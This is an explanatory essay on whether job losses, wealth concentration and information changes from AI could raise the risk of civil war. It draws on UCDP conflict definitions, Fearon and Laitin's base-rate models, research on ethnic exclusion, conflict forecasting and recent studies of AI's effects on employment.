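# Could economic and information shocks from AI raise the risk of civil war?

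## What internal armed conflict is and how AI could affect it

An internal armed conflict is a fight between a government and an organised group inside its own country. When the fighting kills enough people, it becomes a civil war. Blattman and Miguel point out in *Civil War* (2009), their review of the research, that most countries have had at least one internal armed conflict since 1960. Economists and political scientists have repeatedly linked low incomes and weak states to a higher risk of these conflicts.

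Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect several of the same conditions. It may eliminate jobs, concentrate wealth and change what people see and believe. Nobody has traced a civil war to AI's economic effects, so the evidence has to come from earlier income and information shocks. An income shock is a sudden rise or fall in what people or governments earn, from a cause outside their control, such as a collapse in the price of coffee. An information shock is a sudden change in what people can see, say or be persuaded of, caused, for example, by the arrival of radio.

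### Definitions and thresholds

The most widely used definitions come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group at Uppsala University in Sweden that counts deaths in organised violence around the world. For UCDP, an armed conflict requires a government on at least one side, a stated dispute over who governs or who controls some territory, and at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. These deaths include civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment. The conflict is internal if the government is fighting a rebel group, even if foreign troops join in. A conflict with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year is a war, and an internal war is a civil war. Some studies instead add up deaths over the whole conflict, which includes long insurgencies that never have a very bloody year.

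These rules have odd results near the threshold. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) gives the example of a conflict that kills 30 people between June and September, which is listed. If the 30 deaths fall between November and February, with fewer than 25 in each calendar year, the conflict is not listed. If the government fights two rebel groups and 20 people die in the clashes with each, neither group is listed, because the threshold applies to each pair of opponents separately. But a single event can meet the threshold, as the Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland did in 1998.

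A rule that matters more for AI is that UCDP records what the parties say they are fighting over and does not try to code why they are fighting. A rebellion driven by mass unemployment would be recorded as a dispute over government, like dozens of others, and the data would not show how much AI had contributed to it.

Onset means the start of a conflict, as distinct from its continuing or growing deadlier. Because conflicts stop and restart, *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) offers several counts, in which renewed fighting is a new onset only after a gap of one, two, three, five, ten or twenty years. In one version of the data, a country with an ongoing internal conflict cannot have another onset until the fighting stops, while in another it can if a new group takes up arms over a new issue. A yearly chance of onset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing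 which version was used. AI could also prolong or worsen a war already under way, which no onset count would measure.

Several other kinds of violence resemble or border on internal armed conflict, most obviously riots. Since 2022 UCDP has had a separate category for deadly protest, in which informally organised civilians challenge the state and at least 25 people die in a year. Uppsala University's *New data on violent political protest in UCDP* (2022) warns that such protest often happens alongside armed conflict but is not a stage leading to it. To count as a rebel group, a group must have announced a name and must use force in pursuit of a stated political aim, so a crowd with no name or stated political aim that burns down a data centre does not count.

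Terrorism is a harder case because UCDP does not use the word and instead sorts attacks by target. For the attacks of 11 September 2001, UCDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* classifies the two planes that hit the World Trade Center as one-sided violence, meaning the deliberate killing of civilians, and the plane that hit the Pentagon as violence against a state. A terrorist campaign can therefore be part of an internal armed conflict, but only if it is aimed at the government and kills enough people.

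A coup is an attempt by soldiers or officials to seize power from inside the state. Most end quickly and kill few people, but a bloody one can cross the threshold. UCDP's onset data, for example, include a failed coup in Panama in 1989. Miller notes in *add_ucdp_onsets*, a manual page for statistical software, that users may want to recode this entry.

UCDP classifies criminal violence by how the groups are organised, regardless of their motive. It records fighting between drug cartels as "non-state conflict" because neither side is a government. UCDP acknowledges that its figures for Mexico are far too low, because no cartel claims its killings and coders cannot tell who was responsible. This gap matters when assessing the effects of AI, because young men who lose their jobs may well turn to gangs before they turn to rebellion, and a country's murder rate could double without any change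 in its record of armed conflict.

### The count for 2025

In 2025 there were 65 conflicts with a government on at least one side, the most since records began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states*. Eight were between states, also a record. UCDP classifies the other 57 as internal, including the war between Israel and Hamas. Thirteen of the 65 reached the level of war.

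Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people that year, but many of those deaths had little to do with civil war. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths, some 62 per cent of all battle deaths. Another 76,500 people died in one-sided violence, most of them in Sudan, and about 14,500 died in fights between non-state groups. The other 64 conflicts together caused roughly 59,000 battle deaths, as most internal armed conflicts are small.

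The 65 conflicts were also concentrated in only 35 countries, with five each in Myanmar and Israel, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which uses the same data. A typical country has no conflict in a typical year, so risk estimates have to use small yearly probabilities.

These totals call for some caution. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) puts the deaths at more than 255,000, also using UCDP data. The number of wars varies even more by source. *359 Conflicts Globally*, from the Heidelberg conflict research institute HIIK, lists 28 wars for 2025, while UCDP lists 13. Both counts are valid, but they measure different things, so a forecast that "the risk of war will rise by a tenth" means something different under each.

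### Why people and groups fight

Research in this field relies mainly on two economic effects, which can push the risk of conflict in opposite directions. The first is the opportunity-cost effect, in which better-paid work makes joining an armed group less attractive and lost work makes it more attractive. Suppose a driver earns 10 dollars a day and a militia offers 6, so the driver keeps driving. If automated trucks push the wage down to 4, the militia's offer becomes more attractive, though the driver must still weigh the danger, and there must be a militia to join.

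Wealth that can be seized by force gives people more reason to fight for it, or for the state that controls it. This is the prize effect, which economists call rapacity. An oil field is the standard example, since it can't be moved and earns money for whoever holds it.

When the price of a commodity rises, wages may rise too, which keeps people out of armed groups, but there may also be more wealth to seize, which draws them in. Which effect is stronger depends on how much labour the commodity needs. AI could be an exception, because automation may lower many people's wages while raising the profits of a few owners. Both effects would then push people towards joining armed groups. However, it is unclear whether armed groups could seize those profits, since a software company's earnings are harder to take by force than an oil field.

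State capacity is a government's ability to tax, provide services, police its territory and defeat or deter rebels. It explains why the same shock has different results in different places. A strong state can pay unemployment benefits and find an armed group before it grows, while in a weak state an armed group may be the only employer in a district.

None of this fully explains why anyone fights. War is destructive, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives each what it would expect to win, without the losses from fighting. For example, a government and a rebel group might dispute revenue worth 100. The rebels have a 30 per cent chance of winning all of it by war, and war costs each side 10. If they fight, the rebels can expect 20 (30 minus 10) and the government 60 (70 minus 10), so war destroys 20 of the 100. Any settlement that gives the rebels between 20 and 40, and the government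 the rest, leaves both sides better off than war.

Blattman and Miguel explain that theorists have concentrated on two reasons why such a settlement may fail. One is that the sides have different information. If the rebels think their chance of winning is 60 per cent, they expect 50 from war and will refuse anything less, while a government that thinks their chance is 30 per cent will offer at most 40. The rebels could try to prove their strength, but the government has little reason to believe them, because they would claim to be strong even if they were weak.

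The second reason is that neither side can guarantee that it will keep a deal. Suppose the government offers 30 today, but everyone expects its army to be much stronger next year, cutting the rebels' chance of winning to 10 per cent. War will then be worth nothing to the rebels (10 minus 10), and the government will be able to take back the whole share without a fight. No court can make the government keep the deal, so the rebels do better by fighting now, which gives them an expected 20. By this logic, any technology that quickly shifts power between a government and its opponents could be dangerous even if it makes nobody poorer. AI used for surveillance or policing could plausibly have this effect.

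Bargaining theory assumes that the armed groups already exist. Blattman and Miguel judge that economists have made much less progress in explaining why these groups form and hold together, or why individuals decide to fight. The same gap applies to AI, which could leave many people aggrieved and out of work without their forming a rebel army.

### Correlation and cause

The best-known findings come from comparisons across countries. Blattman and Miguel report that civil war is most robustly linked to low income per head, slow economic growth and terrain that favours insurgents. They add that most of this work has trouble separating cause from correlation. Poverty may lead to war, but fear of war also drives away investors and makes a country poor, and a corrupt, weak government can cause both poverty and war.

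A natural experiment is a study that gets around this problem by using chance variation in prices, weather or geography. For example, drought cuts incomes where most people live off unirrigated fields, and neither rebels nor governments can cause a drought. If conflict breaks out more often after dry years than after wet ones in the same places, lost income is a plausible cause. This isn't proof, because rain can affect fighting in other ways, such as by creating mud that stops army trucks. The result also applies to a bad harvest that people expect to recover from, which is different from the permanent loss of an occupation.

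There is no equivalent for AI yet. Rich countries with reliable electricity and good universities tend to adopt AI first, and they already had little civil war. A simple comparison between countries would therefore probably make AI look like a cause of peace.

### Who has asked about AI

Research on advanced AI and war has been almost entirely about great powers, as Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) complain in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. Their paper covers civil wars, but it examines how smaller conflicts might make AI more dangerous, not how AI might affect the risk of conflict. For instance, such conflicts might tempt armies to deploy systems they cannot control. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the two bargaining failures to a war between people and machines, which is a separate problem.

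*The Fourth Industrial Revolution, Artificial Intelligence, and Domestic Conflict* (Hunter, Albert and colleagues, 2023), an article in *Global Society*, is the closest match. It examines how AI might unsettle labour markets, economies and political alliances within states, and how that could affect domestic conflict. It draws on political science, sociology, economics and AI research, and on interviews with ten AI experts from think tanks, universities, multinational technology companies, the military and the cyber field. According to the summary on ExpertFile's *Expert Research* (2025), the article argues that unmanaged disruption can widen inequality and raise the risk of unrest or conflict, and that governments should respond with retraining, adaptive policies and strong governance.

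A few others have addressed parts of the question. Timothy Heath, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that displaced professionals could turn against the state. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) explores a scenario in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, which Carvalho considers unlikely but grave. Veilleux-Lepage's *Beyond Misuse* (2026) presents a theory of the grievances AI creates, but explicitly does not predict how often or when violence will occur.

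Interviews like these can identify mechanisms, but they can't supply a probability. An engineer may know which jobs are about to go, and a political scientist may know which group holds them. But ten people are a small sample, and Hunter and colleagues chose them for their knowledge of AI, not of why rebellions start. Even a hundred interviews couldn't supply a probability, because no interviewee has seen a civil war that AI helped cause. Historical analogies are biased too, because they usually start with the machines that people smashed and overlook the many that nobody touched. Estimates of the size of the effect have to come from studies of harvests, oil and radio, and each time we have to ask how much AI resembles them.

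An assessment for a particular country begins with its starting risk, the yearly chance of civil war onset before any effect of AI. The assessor then asks who would lose and who would gain income from AI, and whether the losses would fall on an excluded group, one with no share in national executive power. The next questions are whether lost income would push people into armed groups, whether AI wealth would strengthen the state or make it more tempting to seize, and whether displaced professionals would deepen elite fragmentation, rivalry among the powerful and educated that turns some of them against the political order. The assessor then considers how likely protest and sabotage are to grow into organised fighting. For the information channel, the assessor reviews the record of radio, mobile phones and social media, then considers what AI adds to propaganda, rumour and recruitment. It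 makes sense to estimate the combined risk and choose measures only after these steps, starting with measures for incomes and then turning to political institutions and information.

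## Estimating a country's risk before AI is considered

Any estimate of AI's effect has to start with a country's existing risk of civil war, because the same proportional increase adds much more risk in some countries than in others. If AI doubled the risk everywhere, a country with a starting risk of 2 per cent a year would go to 4 per cent, while a country at 0.1 per cent would reach only 0.2 per cent.

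The usual way to estimate the starting risk is to compare many countries over many years and see where civil wars began. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) contains the best-known model of this kind. It covers 161 countries and lists 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. The data include 6,610 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there were 1.92 new wars per 100 country-years. About 2.3 wars began each year, with no clear trend, but only about 1.85 ended, so the number in progress kept growing. The steady rate of new wars gives some mild support for applying these old data to the present.

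Fearon and Laitin count a conflict as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people over its whole course, averaged at least 100 deaths a year and killed at least 100 on each side. This definition is looser than the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in a single year, so their figures are somewhat too high for civil wars that meet that threshold.

### From a ten-year chance to a yearly one

Fearon and Laitin used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a civil war starting in a given country in a given year vary with several conditions at once. These conditions include income per head in the previous year, population, mountainous terrain, oil exports and the type of government. Their main analysis leaves out 13 wars against colonial rule because there is no good income data for whole empires.

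Civil war is much less likely in richer countries. With everything else at its median, a country at the tenth percentile of income (573 dollars per head, in 1985 dollars) has an 18 per cent chance of a civil war starting within a decade. The chance is 11 per cent at the median income of 1,995 dollars and 1 per cent at the ninetieth percentile, 9,505 dollars. The 2002 draft by Fearon and Laitin, which many people still cite, gives 17.7 per cent, 10.7 per cent and just under 1 per cent, based on a slightly shorter list of wars.

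To get a yearly figure, start with the chance of peace. A country gets through a decade without a new war only if it gets through each of the ten years. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of ten peaceful years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself ten times, or (1 − p)^10. For the poor country this must equal 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. The tenth root of 0.82 is about 0.980, so p is about 0.020, or 2.0 per cent a year. In general, for a ten-year chance P:

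p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10)

The draft's ten-year chance of 17.7 per cent is equivalent to about 1.9 per cent a year, and its 10.7 per cent to about 1.1. Dividing by ten gives nearly the same results at these levels, but it increasingly understates the annual risk as the ten-year chance grows. A ten-year chance of 60 per cent is equivalent to 8.8 per cent a year, while dividing by ten would give 6.

| Country, otherwise at the median | Chance over ten years (Fearon and Laitin) | Yearly chance |
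| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income (tenth percentile) | 18% | 2.0% |
| Median income | 11% | 1.2% |
| High income (ninetieth percentile) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Not an oil exporter | 10% | 1.0% |
| Oil exporter | 21% | 2.3% |
| No mountains | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| About half mountainous | 13.2% | 1.4% |
| Population of 1.4 million | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Population of 56.3 million | 16.4% | 1.8% |

The median country's risk is given as both 11 and 10 per cent because the oil figures come from a slightly different version of the model. Here, an oil exporter is a country that gets more than a third of its export revenue from fuel.

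Fearon and Laitin report the effects of political conditions as changes in the odds of civil war onset, meaning the chance that a war starts divided by the chance that it doesn't. They measure government with Polity, an index from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. A country counts as unstable if its score moved by three points or more in any of the previous three years, and instability raises the odds of onset by 67 per cent. Mixed regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features and score between −5 and 5, have odds 68 per cent higher than full autocracies.

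If a median country's risk of civil war starts at 1.2 per cent a year, recent instability raises it to about 2.0 per cent, and being a mixed regime as well raises it to about 3.3 per cent. Converting that 3.3 per cent into a ten-year risk would be a mistake, because the conversion formula assumes a constant annual risk, and the country stops counting as unstable after three quiet years. The formula works much better for lasting risk factors, such as mountainous terrain, than for political crises.

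Anyone using these numbers now also has to decide whether to place a country on the income scale by its income in dollars or by its rank among countries. The median country today is considerably richer than the median country of 1945–99, even after adjusting for inflation, so using dollars gives it a lower risk than using its rank. We can't tell from the model which is right, so it seems sensible to calculate both.

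### Does low income mean poverty or a weak state?

Fearon and Laitin think that low income matters mainly because it is a sign of a weak state. A rebel group usually starts out small and would not last long if the government could find it. In their draft, they point out that the active fighters in many wars number only in the hundreds or low thousands, even where thousands of civilians have died. Whether such a small group survives depends on whether the government has roads, local police and soldiers who can tell rebels from villagers. When soldiers attack the wrong village, they drive people to join the rebels.

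The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler favour the opportunity-cost effect instead, in which low wages let rebels recruit fighters for less money. Fearon and Laitin accept that this helps rebels but doubt that it explains most of the link between low income and war. They find that income predicts war better than the share of young men in the population or boys' secondary schooling, both of which should track the supply of recruits. They concede that this finding is consistent with their view but does not prove it.

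A comparison within Africa supports Fearon and Laitin better. Until the late 1980s the rulers of France's former colonies south of the Sahara could usually count on French military help, which strengthened their governments without raising wages. Before 1990 those countries had 0.4 civil war onsets per 100 country-years, compared with 2.3 in the rest of the region. After allowing for income and the other conditions, Fearon and Laitin estimate that French backing cut the yearly odds of civil war onset to about a quarter of their expected level, although the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

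The disagreement affects how dangerous job losses from AI would be. If the risk of civil war depends on state strength, a country could lose many jobs to automation without much added risk, provided its tax revenue and police held up. The same losses would be dangerous even under a capable government if the risk depends on wages instead.

A more basic doubt is whether income affects the risk at all or merely goes along with something else that does. Brückner (2011), in *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War*, added fixed effects to an analysis of Fearon and Laitin's data. These remove every lasting difference between countries, such as geography or colonial history, and every shock that hit the whole world in a given year. Brückner could then compare each country with itself to see whether war started more often when it was poorer than usual.

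Across the world as a whole, the link between income and civil war onset was strong without fixed effects, but it shrank and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero once they were added.

This test can miss a real effect of income, as Brückner acknowledges. It learns nothing about income from countries that never had a civil war, so it ignores the most striking fact in the data, which is that many of those countries are rich. An effect does remain in sub-Saharan Africa, where Brückner used natural experiments to estimate that a 5 per cent fall in income per head raised the chance of a new war over control of the government by more than 7 percentage points. The effect on wars over territory was not significant. Seven points is several times a poor country's total yearly risk in Fearon and Laitin's model, and applying the figure to Brazil or Poland would be reckless. Brückner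 and Ciccone (2007), in *Growth, Democracy, and Civil War*, find that even within Africa, slow growth is linked to war only in countries without democratic institutions.

Income helps identify which countries have a high starting risk, but it is a poor guide to how far the risk would move if AI made a country poorer. Fearon and Laitin estimate that 1,000 dollars less income per head goes with 41 per cent higher odds of civil war, but they get this figure by comparing poorer countries with richer ones. Evidence on what happens to one country in a slump has to come from studies of sudden income changes.

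### Does ethnic division matter?

Fearon and Laitin found no greater risk of civil war in ethnically diverse countries once they allowed for income. Diverse countries do have more civil wars, but they are also poorer on average. The study also found no measurable effect from state discrimination against minority languages or religions, or from income inequality between individuals, though the inequality data were poor and covered only 108 countries. Fearon and Laitin argue that grievances are too common to distinguish the few places where war breaks out.

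Three later studies suggest that they were measuring the wrong kind of division.

The first objection concerns arithmetic. The standard index of diversity, called fractionalisation, is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. It keeps rising as groups multiply, whereas war may be likeliest where two large groups face each other. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, therefore used an index of polarisation. If s is each group's share of the population, the two indices are:

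Fractionalisation = 1 − the sum of s²

Polarisation = 4 × the sum of s²(1 − s)

A country with ten groups of equal size has very high fractionalisation, at 0.90, but polarisation of only 0.36. With two equal groups, fractionalisation falls to 0.50 and polarisation reaches its maximum of 1. Guatemala, which in their data is 55 per cent Ladino, 42 per cent Maya and 3 per cent other groups, scores 0.52 on fractionalisation and 0.96 on polarisation.

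In data on 138 countries from 1960 to 1999, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that polarisation predicted civil war but fractionalisation did not. A one-standard-deviation rise in polarisation was associated with a 67 per cent higher probability of war. Nine of the ten most polarised countries had a civil war between 1960 and 1995, compared with four of the ten most fractionalised.

They counted incidence, meaning whether a war was going on in a given five-year period, rather than onset. Polarisation could therefore produce this result by making wars last longer. Fearon and Laitin, who did study onset, tested whether countries with an ethnic majority and a sizeable minority were at higher risk and found no link. A country's starting risk is about onset, so polarisation deserves less weight in estimating it than the 67 per cent suggests. The index also depends only on group sizes, so a country's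 score would not change if AI-made propaganda taught two groups to loathe each other.

Political exclusion has stronger support as a risk factor. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) asked experts to record which ethnic groups had a share in executive power in each year from 1946 to 2005, then matched the groups to rebellions that reached 25 battle deaths in a year. Conflict began in 0.66 per cent of the years in which a group was excluded and 0.23 per cent of the years in which it was included. Among groups still under the government's control, those that suffered active discrimination rebelled most often, in 0.93 per cent of years.

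That raw comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the included groups contain some that hold all or nearly all the power and by definition cannot rebel against themselves. Without them, the rate for included groups would be about 0.33 per cent. In the regression, which leaves these groups out, excluded groups still have three times the risk of included ones at every level of national income. Losing power carries more risk than never having had it, and a group whose status had dropped in the previous two years was about five times as likely to rebel.

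These risks are for a single group, so a country with several excluded groups has several chances of conflict. They are also based on the lower threshold of 25 deaths. About half of the ethnic conflicts in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* reached 1,000 deaths in a year, so halving the risk of armed conflict gives a rough estimate of the risk of civil war.

Wealth differences between groups seem to add to this. Comparable income surveys don't exist for every ethnic group, so *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) estimates each group's wealth by combining maps of where groups live with a gridded map of economic output. In Yugoslavia in 1990, for instance, the Slovenes were well above the national average by this measure and the Albanians far below it. Both richer and poorer groups fought more often than groups near the average, and exclusion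 raised the risk further.

In their main estimate, Cederman and colleagues find that a group with either half or double the average income has about 2.3 times the odds of conflict of a group at the average. An excluded group with half the average income has more than seven times the odds of an included group at the average. Cederman and colleagues advise some caution. These multipliers rest on only 42 conflicts between 1991 and 2005, and for some countries, such as Myanmar, the map of economic output is too crude to show differences that certainly exist.

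Even so, their work helps explain why Fearon and Laitin found no link between inequality and civil war. A gap between rich and poor within every group is different from a gap between groups, and rebel organisations often recruit along group lines. A country would look more dangerous on a measure of inequality between groups if AI ruined the main industry of an excluded region, but not if it made programmers in every community richer.

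The safer method is to start with an estimate based on income, population and terrain from Fearon and Laitin, then raise it moderately if a large group is shut out of power, and further if that group lost its share of power recently. Poor countries are more likely to be unstable, to exclude groups and to lack a capable state, so multiplying all these factors together would count some of the same risk several times.

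### How well the models forecast

A model that fits past data may still forecast poorly. The most encouraging forecasting result is in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010), which covers 1955 to 2003. With only a few variables, its model distinguished countries heading for instability from those that stayed stable with over 80 per cent accuracy, two years ahead. It was about as accurate for violent civil wars as for nonviolent collapses of democracy.

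Because civil wars are rare, most warnings from a model with 80 per cent accuracy will be wrong. If three out of 150 countries will have an onset, and the model correctly classifies 80 per cent of both the dangerous countries and the safe ones, it will flag two or three of the dangerous countries and about 29 of the 147 safe ones. A flagged country therefore has roughly a 7 or 8 per cent chance of an onset, well above the average of 2 per cent.

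Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argue in *The perils of policy by p-value* that scholars have accumulated statistically significant results that give little accurate guidance about where conflict will start. With thousands of country-years of data, a factor can be statistically significant but barely improve a forecast. They recommend testing models on data not used to build them. Until that becomes routine, they expect little progress beyond the broad statement that income and population are the major causes of conflict.

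Goldstone and colleagues tested their model on separate years, but their choice of years may have made it look more accurate than it is. *The Future is a Moving Target* later found that the model's predictive power varied a great deal over time and was highest in 1995–2004, the period of the original test. The most important factor in the model was partial democracy with factionalism, meaning a half-democratic system in which rival camps pursue their own groups' interests. That combination may not be as dangerous now as it was around the end of the twentieth century, and a technology that changes how politics works would be another reason to doubt that it is.

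Two newer systems update their forecasts every month. ViEWS, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, predicts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, for countries and for small squares on a map. Conflict Forecast, built by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, uses the topics of news articles to estimate the risk of an outbreak. Both rely heavily on recent violence, which is by far the best predictor of more violence. Mueller and Rauh use the term "hard problem" for predicting outbreaks in countries that have long been at peace.

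For Mali or Myanmar, the monthly forecasting systems estimate near-term risk better than a model built on income data from the last century. But most worries about AI concern peaceful countries, such as one where AI might destroy many jobs over ten years. These countries provide little relevant data for the monthly systems, so the slow-moving conditions in Fearon and Laitin's model are still the natural place to start.

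### The argument over the United States

In *How Civil Wars Start* (2022), the political scientist Barbara Walter warned that the United States was closer to civil war than most Americans believed. Walter had served on the Political Instability Task Force, the US government-funded project that produced Goldstone and colleagues' model, and relied on the model's two main warning signs, partial democracy and factionalism. At the end of 2020, after Donald Trump refused to accept the election result, the United States scored 5 on the Polity scale, within the mixed range between autocracy and democracy. It also showed factionalism, because party loyalty had come to follow race and religion. Walter has put the risk of civil war for countries with both signs at just under 4 per cent a year. At 4 per cent, the chance of a civil war starting within ten years is about a third.

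Fearon and Laitin's model gives a rich country about a 1 per cent risk of civil war over the same ten years. This differs so much from Walter's figure because Walter compares the United States with other factional half-democracies, while the 1 per cent figure is based on other rich countries.

Many specialists thought Walter had overstated the risk. The Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer said in early 2022 that very few of the civil war scholars he knew thought the United States was on the brink. Responding in *The Atlantic* to a similar book by Stephen Marche, the Irish writer Fintan O'Toole argued that predictions of civil war can frighten people into preparing for one.

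The cross-national data give the critics considerable support. Leaving aside wars against colonial rule, only two of the 114 civil wars on Fearon and Laitin's list took place in the West. Most of the mixed regimes that fell into civil war were poor, and their governments could not police their own countryside. The effect of mixed regimes is also fragile. It falls just short of statistical significance when periods of collapsed central authority are not counted as mixed regimes. Early violence may also lower a country's democracy score, so the score may partly reflect a conflict that has already begun.

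The United States' Polity score rose three points in 2021, back to 8. Fearon and Laitin's rule counts a three-point change as instability, so the recovery itself would have raised the country's estimated risk. The rule was made for coups and collapsing regimes, and it suits a disputed election poorly.

But Walter's position is stronger than this makes it sound. Walter predicted something closer to a campaign of bombings and assassinations by small groups than to a repeat of 1861, with two armies in the field. Fearon and Laitin also hold that insurgency needs few people and little popular support, and that democracy does not protect against it. Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions. A campaign in which clashes with the authorities killed 30 people in a year could count as an internal armed conflict but would fall far short of a civil war.

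Long peace among rich democracies also doesn't prove that their risk of civil war is zero. If the true risk were 0.27 per cent a year, 20 countries would still have a 5 per cent chance of all going 55 years, or 1,100 country-years in total, without a civil war. Fearon and Laitin's multipliers give a similar figure for a rich country that is both unstable and a mixed regime, raising its risk from 0.1 per cent a year to just under 0.3 per cent.

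A reasonable starting risk for the United States is then between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent a year for a civil war, and higher for a conflict that kills 25 people. An estimate of 4 per cent requires assuming that wealth and a strong state no longer protect a country once its politics turns factional. No rich democracy provides a test of that assumption in the years these models cover.

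## Finding out who loses and who gains income from AI

Once the starting risk is known, an assessor can work out how AI would change incomes in a particular country. This calls for an estimate such as "a 2 per cent fall in national income over five years, mostly in the wages of young people in cities", which, unlike "AI will take jobs", is specific enough to compare with a failed harvest or a fall in the price of coffee.

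Finding out who loses and who gains income from AI requires knowing which occupations it could affect, how many people work in them, how quickly employers are adopting it, and what those workers could earn in other jobs. The first two are fairly easy to find, and many forecasts use only those.

### Exposure and job loss

Economists call a job exposed if AI could do a good part of its tasks or help a worker do them faster. They usually take a list of the tasks in each occupation, rate each task, and then count the people in the occupations that score highly.

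The number of workers counted as exposed to AI depends heavily on how exposure is defined. According to *Generative AI and jobs*, a 2025 index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3 per cent are in the highest exposure category. The share with some exposure is 34 per cent in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* counts only jobs that AI could automate, which make up 14.2 per cent of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income ones. In the poorer group, AI would mainly help the worker in another 16.2 per cent of jobs.

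Jobs exposed to AI will not necessarily disappear, though exposure is often read as job loss. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, warns that the ILO figures are an upper limit on the jobs that AI could affect and do not measure its actual impact. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) found that people were using AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could already do. Even when AI takes over a task, the worker may keep the job. For example, a bookkeeper who no longer types in receipts can take on more clients, if there are more to find.

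### What has happened to jobs in the United States

The United States has the best data on AI and employment, although its starting risk of civil war is low.

The most striking evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and there was no comparable gap among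 older workers.

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, also found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find new work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report researchers' estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

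Other studies find little effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates was not significantly higher in the summer of 2026 than in earlier summers, even counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

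Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, similarly wrote in July 2026 that the company's research showed no significant effect on the US labour market so far. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) contrasts this with the May 2025 forecast by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that unemployment would reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026).

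Some of these findings can be reconciled. The main US household survey classifies unemployed people by their most recent occupation, so a graduate who never gets a first programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer. The Dallas Fed points out that AI could therefore raise unemployment among the young without changing unemployment rates in exposed occupations. Other young people may have settled for less exposed work, where youth employment grew. They would have lost income and prospects without ever being unemployed.

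Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the drop. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that it is not an early sign of AI displacement. One rival explanation is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, which made firms cautious about hiring just before ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates poorly explain a fall concentrated among entry-level workers. Their August data also show the gap still widening long after rates had peaked. But they concede that the gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a weaker pattern. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

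Layoff counts are a limited measure of who loses income from AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), or about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million workers. The count may be too high because firms can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, calls "AI-washing". It also leaves out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI, and most of the evidence of harm is about them.

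The evidence so far suggests that AI has caused a small income shock in the United States, mostly to people starting office careers. Because AI is improving quickly, an assessor should also consider a much larger shock.

### Why few workers in poorer countries are directly exposed

Civil wars mostly happen in poorer countries, where far fewer people do work that a language model can take over. The World Bank reports that in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 per cent of people work in firms with fewer than ten workers and more than half work for themselves. Most of these businesses are in farming, retail and hospitality, and a language model can't do physical work such as weeding a field or carrying bricks.

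However, the few exposed jobs are often among the best in the country. Generative AI reduced job postings for the most exposed white-collar occupations in India, and it reduced postings in China too. Entry-level workers were hit hardest in both countries.

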